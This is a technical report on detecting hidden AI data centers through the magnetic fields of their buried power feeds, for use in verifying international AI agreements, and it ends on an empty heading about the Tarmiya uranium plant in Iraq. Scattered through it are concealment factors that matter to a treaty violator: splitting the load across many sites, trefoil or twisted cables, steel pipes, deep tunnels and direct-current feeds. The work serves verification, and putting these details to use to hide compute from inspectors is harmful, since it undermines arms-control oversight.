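# Magnetic and electromagnetic detection of the power feeds of hidden AI compute sites

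## How power reaches a hidden compute site

A power feed is the set of cables, substations and transformers that brings electricity to a site. Grid current alternates, so the magnetic field it creates around a feed alternates too, at 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in most of the rest of the world. A large cluster of AI chips in a cavern would still need a feed unless the site generated its own power, and soil and rock hardly weaken a field that alternates so slowly. A magnetometer on the ground, in an aircraft or perhaps in orbit might therefore detect a site that is hidden from cameras.

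Interest in detecting hidden compute sites comes from proposals for international agreements to limit AI. Training the most capable systems takes many thousands of specialized chips, and chips are physical objects, so most proposals would have states declare theirs and open them to monitoring. The declarations must be complete, because a state could admit inspectors to every declared site and still train whatever it liked at an undeclared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into parts, one of which is showing that no party has hidden AI data centers or large scattered collections of chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats an unauthorized data center as a violation separate from any forbidden training run at a known one.

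In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) count chips to set a rough upper limit on how much compute a state could hide. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would account for much of the rest and leave about a million with no known owner, which is a loose limit because one actor would have to gather all of them in one place to reach it. They judge that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody tries to conceal them, because the large cooling plant looks odd beside a small building. If sites are actively concealed, they cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

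The obvious way to hide a compute site is to put it underground. Wasil and colleagues list this among the ways to evade satellites, along with pumping waste heat into a large body of water. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied seabed sites and concluded that a cheat would more likely choose an underground site or one disguised as ordinary industry. Rock hides the building and a lake or river can carry off the heat, but electricity still has to reach the site.

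### How much power a cluster draws

Analysts usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a data center chip that Nvidia announced in 2022. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts (MW), or 1 kilowatt per chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give about 130 MW for 100,000, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The higher rate matches the rating of Nvidia's standard server, which is 10.2 kilowatts for eight H100s. Servers seldom draw their full rating, and Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that real jobs draw about 80 percent of it, or roughly 1 kilowatt per chip.

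Neither figure includes the power for cooling, which the feed must also carry. Parshall adds 60 percent for cooling (range 30 to 110 percent), which gives 32 MW for a cluster of 20,000 H100s. At that rate, 10,000 chips need 16 MW and 100,000 need about 160 MW. Teague and colleagues start with the chips alone, which draw 70 MW per 100,000, and reach about 150 MW after adding the rest of the servers and the network switches.

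A chip from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation draws more power than an H100, which is presumably why Teague and colleagues allow for 200 MW if the cluster uses denser hardware. Each Blackwell chip also does more work, so a fixed number of H100-equivalents needs less power than before. The table applies Parshall's allowances for real use and cooling to three Nvidia servers.

| Server | Rated power per H100-equivalent | 10,000 equivalents with cooling | 100,000 equivalents with cooling |
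|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 1.28 kW | about 16 MW | about 160 MW |
| DGX B200 | 0.79 kW | about 10 MW | about 100 MW |
| GB200 NVL4 | 0.66 kW | about 8.5 MW | about 85 MW |

The last row is probably too high, because the GB200 server uses liquid cooling, which tends to take less energy than chilled air. Scher and Thiergart cite a gain in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year, which would come to a factor of 2.6 over the two years between the announcements of the H100 and the GB200. Parshall's figures show a smaller gain, a factor of 1.9. The familiar 10 MW and 130 MW still serve as round numbers for the power feed of a hidden site, though 130 MW is now somewhat high for a builder who can get recent chips.

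A cheater can also split the power load across several sites, because distributed training lets distant clusters work on one model. Scher and Thiergart give the example of replacing one site of 100,000 H100s with twenty sites of 5,000 each. Each small site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. The two argue that inspectors should therefore track chips from the factory onward rather than rely on finding secret data centers. Efforts to detect power feeds have to account for many small sites as well as one large one.

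### From the grid line to the rack

Electricity leaves a power station on transmission lines, which in the United States run at 115 to 765 kilovolts and carry from tens of megawatts to more than a thousand. Substations then lower the voltage in stages. According to Parshall, a distribution substation handles 10 to 100 megawatts and sends it out on feeder lines of 4 to 35 kilovolts. The median feeder in one Oregon utility's data peaked at 6.5 megavolt-amperes, which is close to 6.5 megawatts for a compute load. A final transformer near the customer lowers the voltage to a few hundred volts.

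A large hidden site would need more power than one typical distribution feeder can carry. Ten thousand H100s and their cooling would take up two or three such feeders. A cluster drawing 130 MW would exceed the capacity of a whole distribution substation, so it would need its own transmission-voltage connection and substation, either on the surface or in the cavern.

High voltage matters for detection because the magnetic field depends on current, and for a given power, current falls as voltage rises. In a balanced three-phase circuit, power is √3 times the voltage times the current, ignoring small losses. Delivering 10 megawatts therefore takes about 460 amperes in each conductor at 12.5 kilovolts, but only about 42 at 138 kilovolts. The larger cluster, at 130 megawatts and 138 kilovolts, would need about 540 amperes. Predicting a site's field thus requires knowing its supply voltage as well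 as its power.

A builder who wants secrecy will probably bury the last stretch of the line. At high voltage, a buried line usually consists of three separate cables, each with a copper or aluminum core, thick insulation and an earthed metal sheath. Installers lay the cables in a tight triangle (trefoil formation) or side by side (flat formation). Flat formation sheds heat better but produces a stronger magnetic field.

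Inside the site, large transformers feed smaller ones. Parshall puts the upper limit for a common pad-mounted transformer at about 3 megavolt-amperes, so a 10 MW site would need at least four of these and a 130 MW site more than forty. Each would deliver about 3,600 amperes at 480 volts. The current passes through switchgear and usually battery backup before reaching the racks, where power supplies convert it to the direct current that chips need. These power supplies distort the current they draw, adding harmonics, which are components at multiples of 50 or 60 hertz.

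The cable that feeds the site may be a better target than this low-voltage end, even though the currents are largest there. A transformer or motor is a compact source, a magnetic dipole, so its field falls with the cube of distance, and doubling the distance leaves only an eighth of it. A cable's field fades more slowly, and the cable runs for kilometers, often outside the guarded area.

### Three-phase current and net current

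Grids use three conductors because, as Parshall notes, three currents in sequence deliver constant power and can start a motor without extra windings. The currents have the same size and frequency, and each peaks a third of a cycle after the one before:

I cos(ωt), I cos(ωt − 120°), I cos(ωt + 120°)

These three expressions add up to zero at every instant. When one conductor carries 500 amperes in one direction, the other two carry 250 amperes each in the opposite direction. If all three conductors could occupy the same line, there would be no magnetic field outside them. Real conductors sit a few centimeters to a few tens of centimeters apart, so the cancellation is incomplete close to the cable and improves with distance. A cable carrying enough power for a town can therefore have a modest field a short walk from the trench.

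The cancellation also fails when some of the current returns outside the three conductors. The loads on the phases may be slightly unequal, and if the system is earthed at more than one point, part of the current can return through the soil, a cable sheath or a water pipe. Engineers call the resulting imbalance in the cable the net current, or unbalanced current. From far away, a cable with 540 amperes in each phase and 5 amperes of net current behaves much like a single wire carrying 5 amperes, because the field of the net current weakens more slowly with distance than the field of the balanced currents.

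The three phases of the main current are a third of a cycle apart. For a harmonic at three times the grid frequency, that offset is a full cycle, so the harmonic currents in the three phases peak together and add up. Transformers with windings connected in a triangle trap most of this harmonic before it reaches the high-voltage side, so a data center's distortion may never appear at full strength on the buried cable outside.

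Net current cannot be calculated from the size of the cluster, because it depends on how engineers laid and earthed that particular installation. A careful builder also has good reason to keep it small.

### What the soil does to the field

An alternating magnetic field drives weak currents in any conducting material it enters, and those currents oppose it. The measure of the effect is the skin depth, the distance over which the material reduces the field to about 37 percent. For soil and rock, in meters, it is roughly

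503 × √(resistivity ÷ frequency)

with the resistivity in ohm-meters and the frequency in hertz. Ordinary moist soil has a resistivity of around 100 ohm-meters, which gives a skin depth of about 700 meters at 50 hertz and 650 meters at 60. Wet clay, at 10 ohm-meters, still gives over 200 meters. A cable normally lies about a meter down, so the earth above it removes less than one percent of the field. Even 100 meters of hard rock at 1,000 ohm-meters would take away only about 4 percent.

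Soil weakens high-frequency fields more than low-frequency ones. A radio signal at one megahertz has a skin depth of only about 5 meters in the same moist soil, so the computers' radio noise stays in the cavern while the power feed's low-frequency magnetic field gets out. The earthed sheath and the conducting soil block the feed's electric field, so only its magnetic field can be detected.

Burial hides the cable from view but does little to contain its magnetic field. A steel pipe around all three cables is much better, holding in much of the field. Steel conducts well and is strongly magnetic, so its skin depth at grid frequency is around a millimeter. Utilities have long run some high-voltage cables in such pipes for ordinary engineering reasons, so their use is not proof of bad intent.

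### Units and noise floors

The tesla, the unit of magnetic field, is very large. The Earth's steady field is about 50 microtesla (millionths of a tesla). One ampere in a long straight wire makes a field of 0.2 microtesla at one meter. Farther away, the useful units are the nanotesla (a thousandth of a microtesla) and the picotesla (a thousandth of a nanotesla). The Earth's field is about 50 million picotesla, but it hardly changes, so a sensor can filter it out and keep only fields that oscillate at 50 or 60 hertz.

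A sensor's noise floor is the weakest field it can detect above its own random noise. Makers state it in units such as picotesla per square root of hertz because the weakest detectable field depends on how long the sensor measures. A 100-second measurement can isolate a frequency band about a hundredth of a hertz wide, and the noise in that band is a tenth of the stated figure. A magnetometer with a floor of 10 picotesla per root hertz can therefore reach about 1 picotesla in 100 seconds, and 0.1 picotesla in a little under three hours, provided that it stays still and tracks small changes in the grid's frequency.

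Longer measurement reduces only random noise, however. Every other line, transformer and refrigerator on the same grid produces a magnetic field at the same frequency as the hidden feed, and an hour of measurement strengthens all these signals equally relative to the noise. A sensor's quoted noise floor does not include this interference, called clutter. A claim of long-range detection based only on the sensor's sensitivity therefore ignores clutter, which may well be the harder problem.

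### What the verification papers claim

Wasil and colleagues list energy monitoring among the methods a state could use without the other side's consent. The state could steal grid data or use devices to measure activity on the grid, though they do not say what the devices are or how close they would have to be. It could then estimate a site's computing capacity from its energy use, but they concede that such coarse figures might reveal only large violations. They add that the monitored state could evade detection by masking its consumption or putting the data center inside a power plant.

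Scher and Thiergart include both power grid analysis and geophysical sensing in their catalog. The geophysical entry covers detecting underground construction but not power cables, and they warn that it may not distinguish a data center from any other excavation. They are also doubtful about power analysis, because a 6 MW site has too small a footprint to stand out and a state able to build naval reactors could secretly supply far more power than that.

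The case for grid data is stronger where someone can obtain it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests that even coarse information about a country's electrical infrastructure could expose omissions from its list of data centers, although it would reveal very little about what the chips were computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues worry that a map of the grid is valuable to an enemy and that an inspector's questions about it may give away what the inspector already knows. Parshall finds that grid meters could often pick out loads as small as 25 kilowatts. That finding holds for a country policing its own territory with meters it trusts, but a government hiding a cluster would control the readings.

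*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that uses a meter outside the operator's control, such as one clamped on an input cable. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. To clamp a meter on a cable, however, someone must first find the cable.

Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to addressing remote sensing. They expect a steady 10 MW load to be visible to the utility but to blend in with smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines and the several hundred or more declared data centers of that size. They call geophysical sensing, in which they include vibration, sound and the electromagnetic emissions of computing equipment, "a confirmation tool, not a search tool", because the sensors must be placed near a site that someone already suspects. They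 take this view from a primer by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence and do not estimate a detection range. It may be right for the computers, whose emissions fade within meters of rock. It is less clearly right for the feed, because a cable can extend for kilometers beyond the fence and its field passes through the ground.

The papers leave two questions open. One is how far away a sensor can detect a feed carrying tens of megawatts, given that the magnetic fields from its currents partly cancel and the rest of the grid adds background noise. The other is whether the feed is easier to find than the cavern. Building and running a cavern site produces excavated rock, tunnel mouths and waste heat, all of which a builder can try to disguise. The feed has to meet the public grid at a point the builder cannot choose freely, but every industrial region contains many heavily loaded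 cables, so detecting one would not by itself identify a hidden site.

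## The magnetic field of a buried cable carrying 50 megawatts

A site drawing 50 megawatts would hold about 31,000 H100s, at 1.6 kilowatts per chip with cooling. That is well inside the range that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might hide. Suppose one buried three-phase circuit, straight and many kilometers long, carries all of this power. Its magnetic field depends on the current in each conductor, the spacing between conductors, and the net current. The cable's design fixes the first two, so anyone can calculate their effect. The net current has to be measured or guessed, and at long range it matters more than the other two.

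### From megawatts to amperes

For a balanced circuit, the current in each conductor is

I = P ÷ (√3 × V)

where P is the power and V is the voltage between any two conductors. Fifty megawatts takes 875 amperes at 33 kilovolts, 219 amperes at 132 kilovolts and 72 amperes at 400 kilovolts. These are root-mean-square values, the usual average for alternating quantities, and so are the fields calculated from them. Peak values are 1.4 times higher.

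The 400-kilovolt cable carries a twelfth of the current of the 33-kilovolt one, so with the same conductor spacing its field is a twelfth as strong. In practice the difference is smaller. Cables for higher voltages need thicker insulation, which holds the conductors farther apart. The insulation also acts as a capacitor that charges and discharges on every cycle, and at 400 kilovolts this takes roughly 15 amperes per kilometer, regardless of how much power the computers draw. Five kilometers of cable would raise the current at the grid end from 72 amperes to about 100.

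At 33 kilovolts, the lowest of the three voltages, 50 megawatts requires 875 amperes, which is a lot for one circuit. The large 132-kilovolt cable modeled and measured in *Evaluation of the power frequency magnetic field generated by three-core armored cables* (del-Pino-López, Cruz-Romero and Bravo-Rodríguez, 2024) has copper conductors of 800 square millimeters and is rated for 732 amperes. A 33-kilovolt feed would probably use two or more circuits. The 132-kilovolt case is the most natural of the three for a site of this size and is the main example below.

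### The field of three balanced currents

A single long wire carrying a current I makes a field of

B = μ0·I ÷ (2πr)

at a distance r, where μ0 is the magnetic constant. With the distance in meters, this comes to 0.2 microtesla per ampere, divided by r. A second wire beside it, carrying the same current the other way, nearly cancels this field. What survives is the difference between 1/r and 1/(r + s), where s is the spacing of the wires, and when r is much larger than s that difference is close to s/r². So the field of the pair falls with the square of distance.

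Three balanced conductors in flat formation reduce to two such pairs. The currents sum to zero, so the current in the middle conductor is always equal and opposite to the other two added together. One can therefore treat the middle conductor as the return path for each of its neighbors. The two pairs lie on opposite sides of the center, so their effects subtract, and the total depends on the difference between the two outer currents. Two equal currents a third of a cycle apart differ by √3 times either one. The far field in flat formation is then

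B ≈ √3·μ0·I·s ÷ (2πr²)

In trefoil the three conductors are all the same distance from each other. The imbalance between them points in a direction that turns through a full circle on every cycle, with constant strength, and the same sort of sum gives

B ≈ √(3/2)·μ0·I·s ÷ (2πr²)

At equal spacing, a trefoil arrangement produces 71 percent of the field of a flat one. *FLOWERS* (Gill, Hutchison and colleagues, 2025), a study of the cables that bring offshore wind power ashore in Britain, uses the same trefoil formula but replaces the spacing with the distance from the center of the cable to each core.

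Some cables produce a much weaker field than either formula predicts. Below the highest voltages, makers often twist the three cores around each other inside a single sheath, so that the small imbalance points in a different direction at each position along the cable and cancels out at a distance. *Analytical Formula for Calculations of Armour Losses in Three-Core Power Cables* (2024) gives the field of such a cable as a series of Bessel functions of the distance divided by the pitch, the length of one full twist. These functions decay exponentially, so each extra pitch of distance weakens the field by a factor of more than 500. The cable that del-Pino-López and colleagues measured has a pitch of 2.8 meters. In theory, the field from balanced currents in a cable like that is too weak to be worth measuring at 20 meters.

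### Checking the formulas against British cables

Britain's National Grid publishes figures for typical and extreme cables on EMFs.info, its website on electric and magnetic fields. The page *Distribution cables* describes a deliberately exaggerated cable, buried one meter deep, with 1,000 amperes in each phase and its conductors one meter apart. *Underground cables with multiple conductors* gives the measurement height as one meter above ground, so a sensor at that height directly over the trench is two meters from the middle conductor.

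| Horizontal distance | Published field | Flat formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 72 µT | 87 µT |
| 5 m | 12 µT | 12 µT |
| 10 m | 3.4 µT | 3.3 µT |
| 20 m | 0.9 µT | 0.86 µT |
| 30 m | 0.4 µT | 0.38 µT |
| 50 m | 0.1 µT | 0.14 µT |

The only real disagreement is directly above the cable, where the spacing between the wires is half the distance to the cable and the approximation should fail. An exact sum of the three wires' fields also gives 72 microtesla there.

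For ordinary 132-kilovolt cables, the page lists fields of 9.62 microtesla above a flat circuit and 0.10 microtesla at 20 meters, compared with 2.38 and 0.02 for trefoil. It does not give the current. According to EMF-Portal, a database of research on electromagnetic fields, the flat conductors lie 0.3 meters apart. With that spacing, all four of the published flat values imply a current of about 375 amperes. If the trefoil circuit carries the same current, its conductors must be about 0.1 meters apart, which is the thickness of one cable. Closer spacing thus accounts for most of the fourfold difference between the two layouts, and the triangular trefoil layout accounts for a factor of 1.4.

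At 132 kilovolts, 375 amperes would deliver 86 megawatts. A 50-megawatt feed at that voltage would produce a field 58 percent as strong, about 5.6 microtesla above a flat circuit. An, Maeng and colleagues calculated an average of 1.79 microtesla above a Korean line in *An analysis of the measured magnetic fields of underground cable*. The line's two circuits carried 70 and 71 amperes, close to the current in the 400-kilovolt example. Anyone standing on the trench with a cheap meter could detect any of these cables.

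### Why net current wins at a distance

Net current has no partner close by to cancel it, so near the cable it follows the law for a single wire:

B = μ0·I(net) ÷ (2πr)

EMFs.info's table for an 11-kilovolt cable illustrates this law. The cable has twisted cores, and EMFs.info attributes its field to net current in the sheath. The field falls from 0.75 microtesla above the cable to 0.06 at 20 meters, a factor of about 12, while the field of the flat 132-kilovolt circuit falls by a factor of nearly 100 over the same distance. The values fit a net current of about 5.6 amperes. At 20 meters, the field of this small local cable is three times that of the trefoil circuit, which carries enough power for a town.

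Setting the two formulas equal gives the distance beyond which the field from net current exceeds the balanced field. For the 50-megawatt feed at 132 kilovolts, with one ampere of net current, that distance is about 110 meters in flat formation (with 0.3-meter spacing) and 27 meters in trefoil (with 0.1-meter spacing). The distance is inversely proportional to the net current, so it rises to about 1.1 kilometers and 270 meters at a tenth of an ampere and falls to about 11 meters and 2.7 meters at ten amperes.

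The single-wire law fails at large enough distances because the net current must return somewhere. If it returns in the cable's own sheath, the magnetic fields of the two currents nearly cancel outside the cable. If it returns in a water pipe ten meters away, a distant sensor measures the field of two wires ten meters apart. The field reaches farthest when the current returns through the soil.

Direct current flowing through soil would spread out almost without limit. Alternating current stays closer to the cable because its changing field opposes the flow of current farther away. An alternating field in the ground falls below 5 percent of its surface strength after three skin depths (*Revisiting magnetotelluric theory*, 2026). Since current in soil follows the electric field, most of the return current flows within a few skin depths of the surface. Engineers have to include this current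 when they calculate the electrical properties of a buried cable. *MoM-SO* (2014), a method for calculating these properties, includes it by treating the air and the ground as two layers.

For estimating the field at a distance there is a handy approximation, in which the whole return current flows in a single imaginary wire about 1.4 skin depths below the surface. In moist soil at 50 hertz that is about a kilometer down. A sensor 100 meters from the cable is much closer to the cable than to this imaginary wire, so the single-wire law works well. A sensor 10 kilometers away is about equally far from both, and the field there is approximately

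B ≈ μ0·I(net)·1.4δ ÷ (2πr²)

where δ is the skin depth. This is the same inverse-square law as for the balanced currents, except that the spacing is now a kilometer instead of a few tens of centimeters. That is why a net current of one ampere can beat a balanced current of 219 amperes at every distance beyond the crossover, even after the ground return has weakened it.

The effect depends on the geology. At 10 kilometers, moist soil of 100 ohm-meters cuts the single-wire field to a tenth, wet clay cuts it to about 3 percent, and hard rock of 1,000 ohm-meters cuts it to a third. A builder who digs a cavern will usually want hard rock, and the net-current field reaches farthest through it.

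### The 50-megawatt case from 20 meters to 10 kilometers

The table applies these formulas to a flat circuit with its conductors 0.3 meters apart and a trefoil circuit with a spacing of 0.1 meters. The spacing is the same at every voltage, which slightly understates the field of the 400-kilovolt cable. Distances are measured from the cable itself, and the figures in brackets allow for a return current in moist soil.

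| Source of the field | 20 m | 100 m | 1 km | 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 kV, 875 A, flat | 230 nT | 9.1 nT | 91 pT | 0.9 pT |
| 33 kV, 875 A, trefoil | 54 nT | 2.1 nT | 21 pT | 0.2 pT |
| 132 kV, 219 A, flat | 57 nT | 2.3 nT | 23 pT | 0.2 pT |
| 132 kV, 219 A, trefoil | 13 nT | 0.5 nT | 5 pT | 0.05 pT |
| 400 kV, 72 A, flat | 19 nT | 0.8 nT | 8 pT | 0.08 pT |
| 400 kV, 72 A, trefoil | 4 nT | 0.2 nT | 2 pT | 0.02 pT |
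| Net current of 0.1 A | 1 nT | 0.2 nT | 20 pT | 2 pT (0.2 pT) |
| Net current of 1 A | 10 nT | 2 nT | 200 pT | 20 pT (2 pT) |
| Net current of 10 A | 100 nT | 20 nT | 2,000 pT | 200 pT (20 pT) |

At 1 kilometer the ground return makes little difference in moist soil. At 10 kilometers the values in the balanced rows are rough, because currents that the cable induces in the ground could raise or lower them by a factor of a few.

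The last column also assumes that the cable is much longer than 10 kilometers. Even without any return current, a straight 5-kilometer feed from the nearest substation would produce only a quarter of the listed net-current field 10 kilometers from its midpoint. Farther away, the whole circuit starts to act as a magnetic dipole, and its field fades even faster. The 10-kilometer figures are therefore best read as upper limits.

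A magnetometer that can resolve 1 picotesla in a 100-second measurement could in principle detect the balanced field of the 132-kilovolt feed at about 5 kilometers if the cables lie flat, or at a little over 2 kilometers in trefoil. One ampere of net current on a very long cable would extend the range to about 14 kilometers in moist soil. These ranges ignore clutter, which hardly matters at 20 meters, where the signal is tens of nanotesla. At 1 kilometer the signal is tens or hundreds of picotesla, and an ordinary street cable a few hundred meters from the sensor could produce as much.

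### How large net currents are on real cables

The net-current rows of the table span a factor of a hundred. A good measurement would narrow that range, but few exist. Engineers usually describe the imbalance by its zero-sequence current, the part that flows in step in all three phases. The net current is three times this. *Measurement and analysis of zero sequence current levels during normal operation* (2019) reports readings from Dutch circuits at 150 and 380 kilovolts, taken because such currents can interfere with nearby railways, and notes that the literature is scarce. The zero-sequence current stayed constant as the load rose on the 150-kilovolt circuits, but increased with load on three of the 380-kilovolt circuits. Every value was below those that engineers assume in interference studies.

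The 150-kilovolt result complicates estimating a site's size from far away. If net current does not follow the load, the strongest part of the distant field does not indicate how much power the site draws, and a half-empty site could produce the same field as a full one.

The quantity is hard to measure even with access to the circuit, because it is the small remainder after three large currents nearly cancel. An error of half a percent in one reading of 219 amperes is more than an ampere. *Zero-Sequence current measurement uncertainty in three-phase power systems during normal operation* (Nauta and Serra, 2021) covers errors of this kind.

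In a controlled test, Del-Pino-López and colleagues hung a 132-kilovolt cable 1.24 meters above the ground and ran 745 amperes through each core. They measured a net current of less than 3 amperes in the steel armor, which they attributed to a slight imbalance in the supply. They also measured 187 amperes in the metal sheaths, but these currents circulate among the three cores and almost cancel, so they add little to the distant field. Three amperes is 0.4 percent of the phase current. The same proportion would give just under 1 ampere for the 50-megawatt feed at 132 kilovolts, but the Dutch readings are a reason to distrust such scaling, and armor current in a laboratory is only a rough guide to what leaves a working cable.

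The British 11-kilovolt table implies a higher net current, 5.6 amperes, but according to EMFs.info the net current in these cables varies widely and nobody can predict it accurately. Local distribution cables connect to earth at many points, so a dedicated high-voltage feed may well carry less. For the 50-megawatt site, a few tenths of an ampere to a few amperes seems a reasonable guess, so the middle of the three rows is the one to use.

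Beach measurements provide indirect evidence. In the summer and autumn of 2024, Gill and colleagues measured the field along 100-meter lines crossing buried cables at twelve sites around the British coast. Most were alternating-current cables from wind farms. At four sites, the data on current and burial depth were good enough to compare the readings with the balanced formula. At all four, the measured fields were stronger than predicted and fell more slowly than the inverse square of distance. On most of the plots, the rate of decline seemed to change at around 10 meters.

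In *Persistent Magnetic Fields from Subsea HVAC Cables*, Caradonna, Sigray and colleagues fitted a new model to field data and found an extra component that dominates far from the cable. They estimate that the field extends almost 100 meters, eight times as far as earlier models predicted. They conclude that twisting the cores may reduce the field less than engineers believe.

Net current would explain both findings. Its field fades slowly with distance and becomes dominant at about the right distance, and twisting cannot cancel it because the cable carries no equal and opposite current. Neighboring cables might also account for some of the excess, since most of the sites had several, although Gill and colleagues left out those with obvious interference. Either way, the balanced formula is unreliable beyond the first 10 or 20 meters, where it underestimates the fields of real cables.

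### Layout, shielding and depth

Engineers have spent decades reducing the magnetic fields of buried cables because people worry about living near power lines. Their results give rough bounds on how much the range in the table could shrink, but they aim to limit exposure about a meter above the trench, which is a different problem from limiting the field a kilometer away. The British limit for public exposure is 360 microtesla. Even the exaggerated cable with meter-wide spacing produces only a fifth of that, so the limit does not restrict long-range fields.

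Burying a line reduces its distant field more than anything done to it afterward, because the far field of balanced currents is proportional to the spacing between conductors, and overhead conductors hang several meters apart. With conductors 4 meters apart, an overhead line carrying the same 219 amperes would have a balanced field of about 300 picotesla at 1 kilometer, compared with 23 for the flat buried cable. Close to the line, the buried cable has the stronger field. National Grid's *Electric and magnetic fields*, a leaflet about a new connection in southwest England, gives up to 31 microtesla for its buried 400-kilovolt cables under normal conditions and 5 to 15 for the overhead line. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *High voltage lines and health* (2007) puts the changeover at about 10 meters to the side. Any overhead stretch of the feed will be the easiest part to photograph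 and to detect by its balanced currents.

Italy set a much stricter limit of 3 microtesla for new lines in 2003. In *Magnetic field mitigation above a double trefoil HV underground power line*, Zucca and Ribaldone (2005) worked out how a 132-kilovolt line in Turin could meet it. The line has two trefoil circuits side by side, with 500 amperes in each conductor. Changing only the positions of the phases cut the maximum field one meter above the ground from about 4.8 microtesla to 1.1. The field was higher at the joints, where workers have to spread the cables apart, so the line needed aluminum shields there.

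Because the balanced field falls with the square of distance, weakening it by a factor of 4.4 shortens the detection range by a factor of only 2.1. For two circuits laid some distance apart, EMFs.info shows that the phase order that cancels the field to the sides strengthens it directly over the cables, so the best arrangement may depend on where the field is measured. The site also notes that real circuits never carry quite equal currents, so their fields cancel less well than its calculations suggest.

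Metal around the cable can also weaken the balanced field. In simulations by del-Pino-López and colleagues, a single layer of steel armor halved the field of a 220-kilovolt cable and a double layer cut it by a factor of 2.7, while nonmagnetic armor had no effect. ELEK, a company that sells cable design software, says welded metal covers can reduce the field more than tenfold, which would cut the detection range of an inverse-square field to about a third.

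A metal enclosure that carries no net current of its own does not change the average field outside it due to the cable's net current. By Ampère's law, the field averaged around a closed loop depends only on the total current passing through the loop, and the enclosure leaves that total unchanged. A cable could therefore meet the strictest exposure limit in Europe and still have nearly the same field at a kilometer as an unshielded cable with the same net current.

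Burying a cable deeper weakens its field at the surface by putting the cable farther from the sensor. Utilities sometimes run cables through tunnels 10 or more meters down, and EMFs.info's *Underground transmission cables* says the field at the surface is often lower than the background from other sources. At 30 meters, the flat 132-kilovolt feed would produce 25 nanotesla at the surface directly above, and one ampere of net current would add about 7. A good magnetometer could easily detect fields of this size, but they are unremarkable in a town. The tunnel makes almost no difference to a sensor a kilometer away, because 30 meters of depth adds less than half a meter to the distance.

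At one site, Gill and colleagues could not find the line of 220-kilovolt cables in drilled holes an estimated 5.5 to 7 meters down, even with route data and a handheld meter for tracing cables. The strongest reading came 15 to 20 meters from where they expected it. The wind was so light that day that the cables carried less than a tenth of their maximum power. A cluster in steady use would load its feed far more heavily, but an inspector would not usually have the route.

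### Direct current

A feed could also carry direct current, which produces a steady field. At ±200 kilovolts, 50 megawatts takes 125 amperes, flowing out along one conductor and back along the other. With the conductors 0.1 meters apart, the field at 1 kilometer would be about 2.5 picotesla, half that of the trefoil cable at 132 kilovolts. More importantly, a sensor tuned to 50 or 60 hertz would not register a steady field. Detecting it would require separating it from the Earth's own field, which drifts by tens of nanotesla on an ordinary day, and from the fields of iron and magnetic rock in the area.

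A buried direct-current cable can be detected magnetically at close range. Hutchison, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Anthropogenic electromagnetic fields (EMF) influence the behaviour of bottom-dwelling marine species*, measured one between Connecticut and Long Island. At 330 megawatts and 1,175 amperes, it raised the field on the seabed by up to 14 microtesla, from a background of 51. In proportion, 50 megawatts would raise it by up to about 2 microtesla. The researchers also found unexpected alternating fields, so direct current does not necessarily remove every signal at other frequencies. A direct-current feed still needs a large installation on the surface or in the cavern, because direct-current links join the main network at a converter station (EMFs.info, *Electricity systems and sources*).

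Searching for an unknown cable by its steady field would be much harder. *Modeling Magnetic Fields from a DC Power Cable* describes a 2014 survey in which a boat towed two magnetometers across the known path of a 400-megawatt cable under San Francisco Bay. The boat crossed the path in four places, including at the San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge. Steel structures like the bridge also disturb a steady field, and a searcher without a map of the route would have to distinguish the cable from all of them.

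## Tarmiya, Iraq: a secret plant with a buried power feed

The closest historical parallel to a hidden compute site is a uranium-enrichment plant that Iraq built in the late 1980s at Tarmiya, on the Tigris 45 kilometers north of Baghdad. A buried feed could supply the plant's main building with more than 100 megawatts, enough to run about 60,000 H100s with their cooling. Foreign intelligence agencies did not learn what the plant was for until after the Gulf War of 1991.

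Iraq had chosen electromagnetic isotope separation, in which a machine called a calutron sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. The heavier isotope follows a wider curve than the lighter one and lands in a different collector. The United States used calutrons in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned them. They use a great deal of electricity, but Iraq had a large hydroelectric capacity that lay idle much of the time, according to Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. Davis and Kay, who both inspected Iraqi sites after the war, call the failure to consider calutrons a major intelligence error. They recall that some experts still found the idea hard to believe after inspectors had begun to uncover the program.

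### The power supply

Davis and Kay describe a 30-kilovolt underground line to the site from a major substation several kilometers away. A second substation, on the site, could handle 175 megawatts and distributed the power through more underground cables. The main process building, which inspectors called building 33, measured about 80 by 120 meters. Two smaller buildings beside it held 132 transformers of 1 megawatt each. Another 25 transformers, of 1 to 2 megawatts each, served a smaller process building.

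The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which ran the nuclear inspections, gives similar figures in its *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991). It puts the supply at more than 100 megawatts for building 33 and about 40 for the smaller building 245.

*Deception Activities*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives a different version. It puts a 150-megawatt substation several kilometers away and describes the plant as having "no visible electrical capacity". FAS may have merged the two substations into one. The discrepancy matters because an outdoor 175-megawatt substation is a large yard of transformers and switchgear, which a trained analyst should recognize from above. Either Iraq housed the equipment indoors, as it did the smaller transformers, or the plant's electrical capacity was visible and analysts missed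 it. In both versions, the line into the site ran underground.

FAS lists the buried line among the measures that helped Iraq fool Western imagery analysts. The plant also had no security fence, because it stood inside a large military zone, and it had triple filters to keep traces of uranium out of the air. It is reasonable to infer that Iraq buried the line to hide it, but utilities also bury cables at this voltage for ordinary reasons.

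### How inspectors identified the plant

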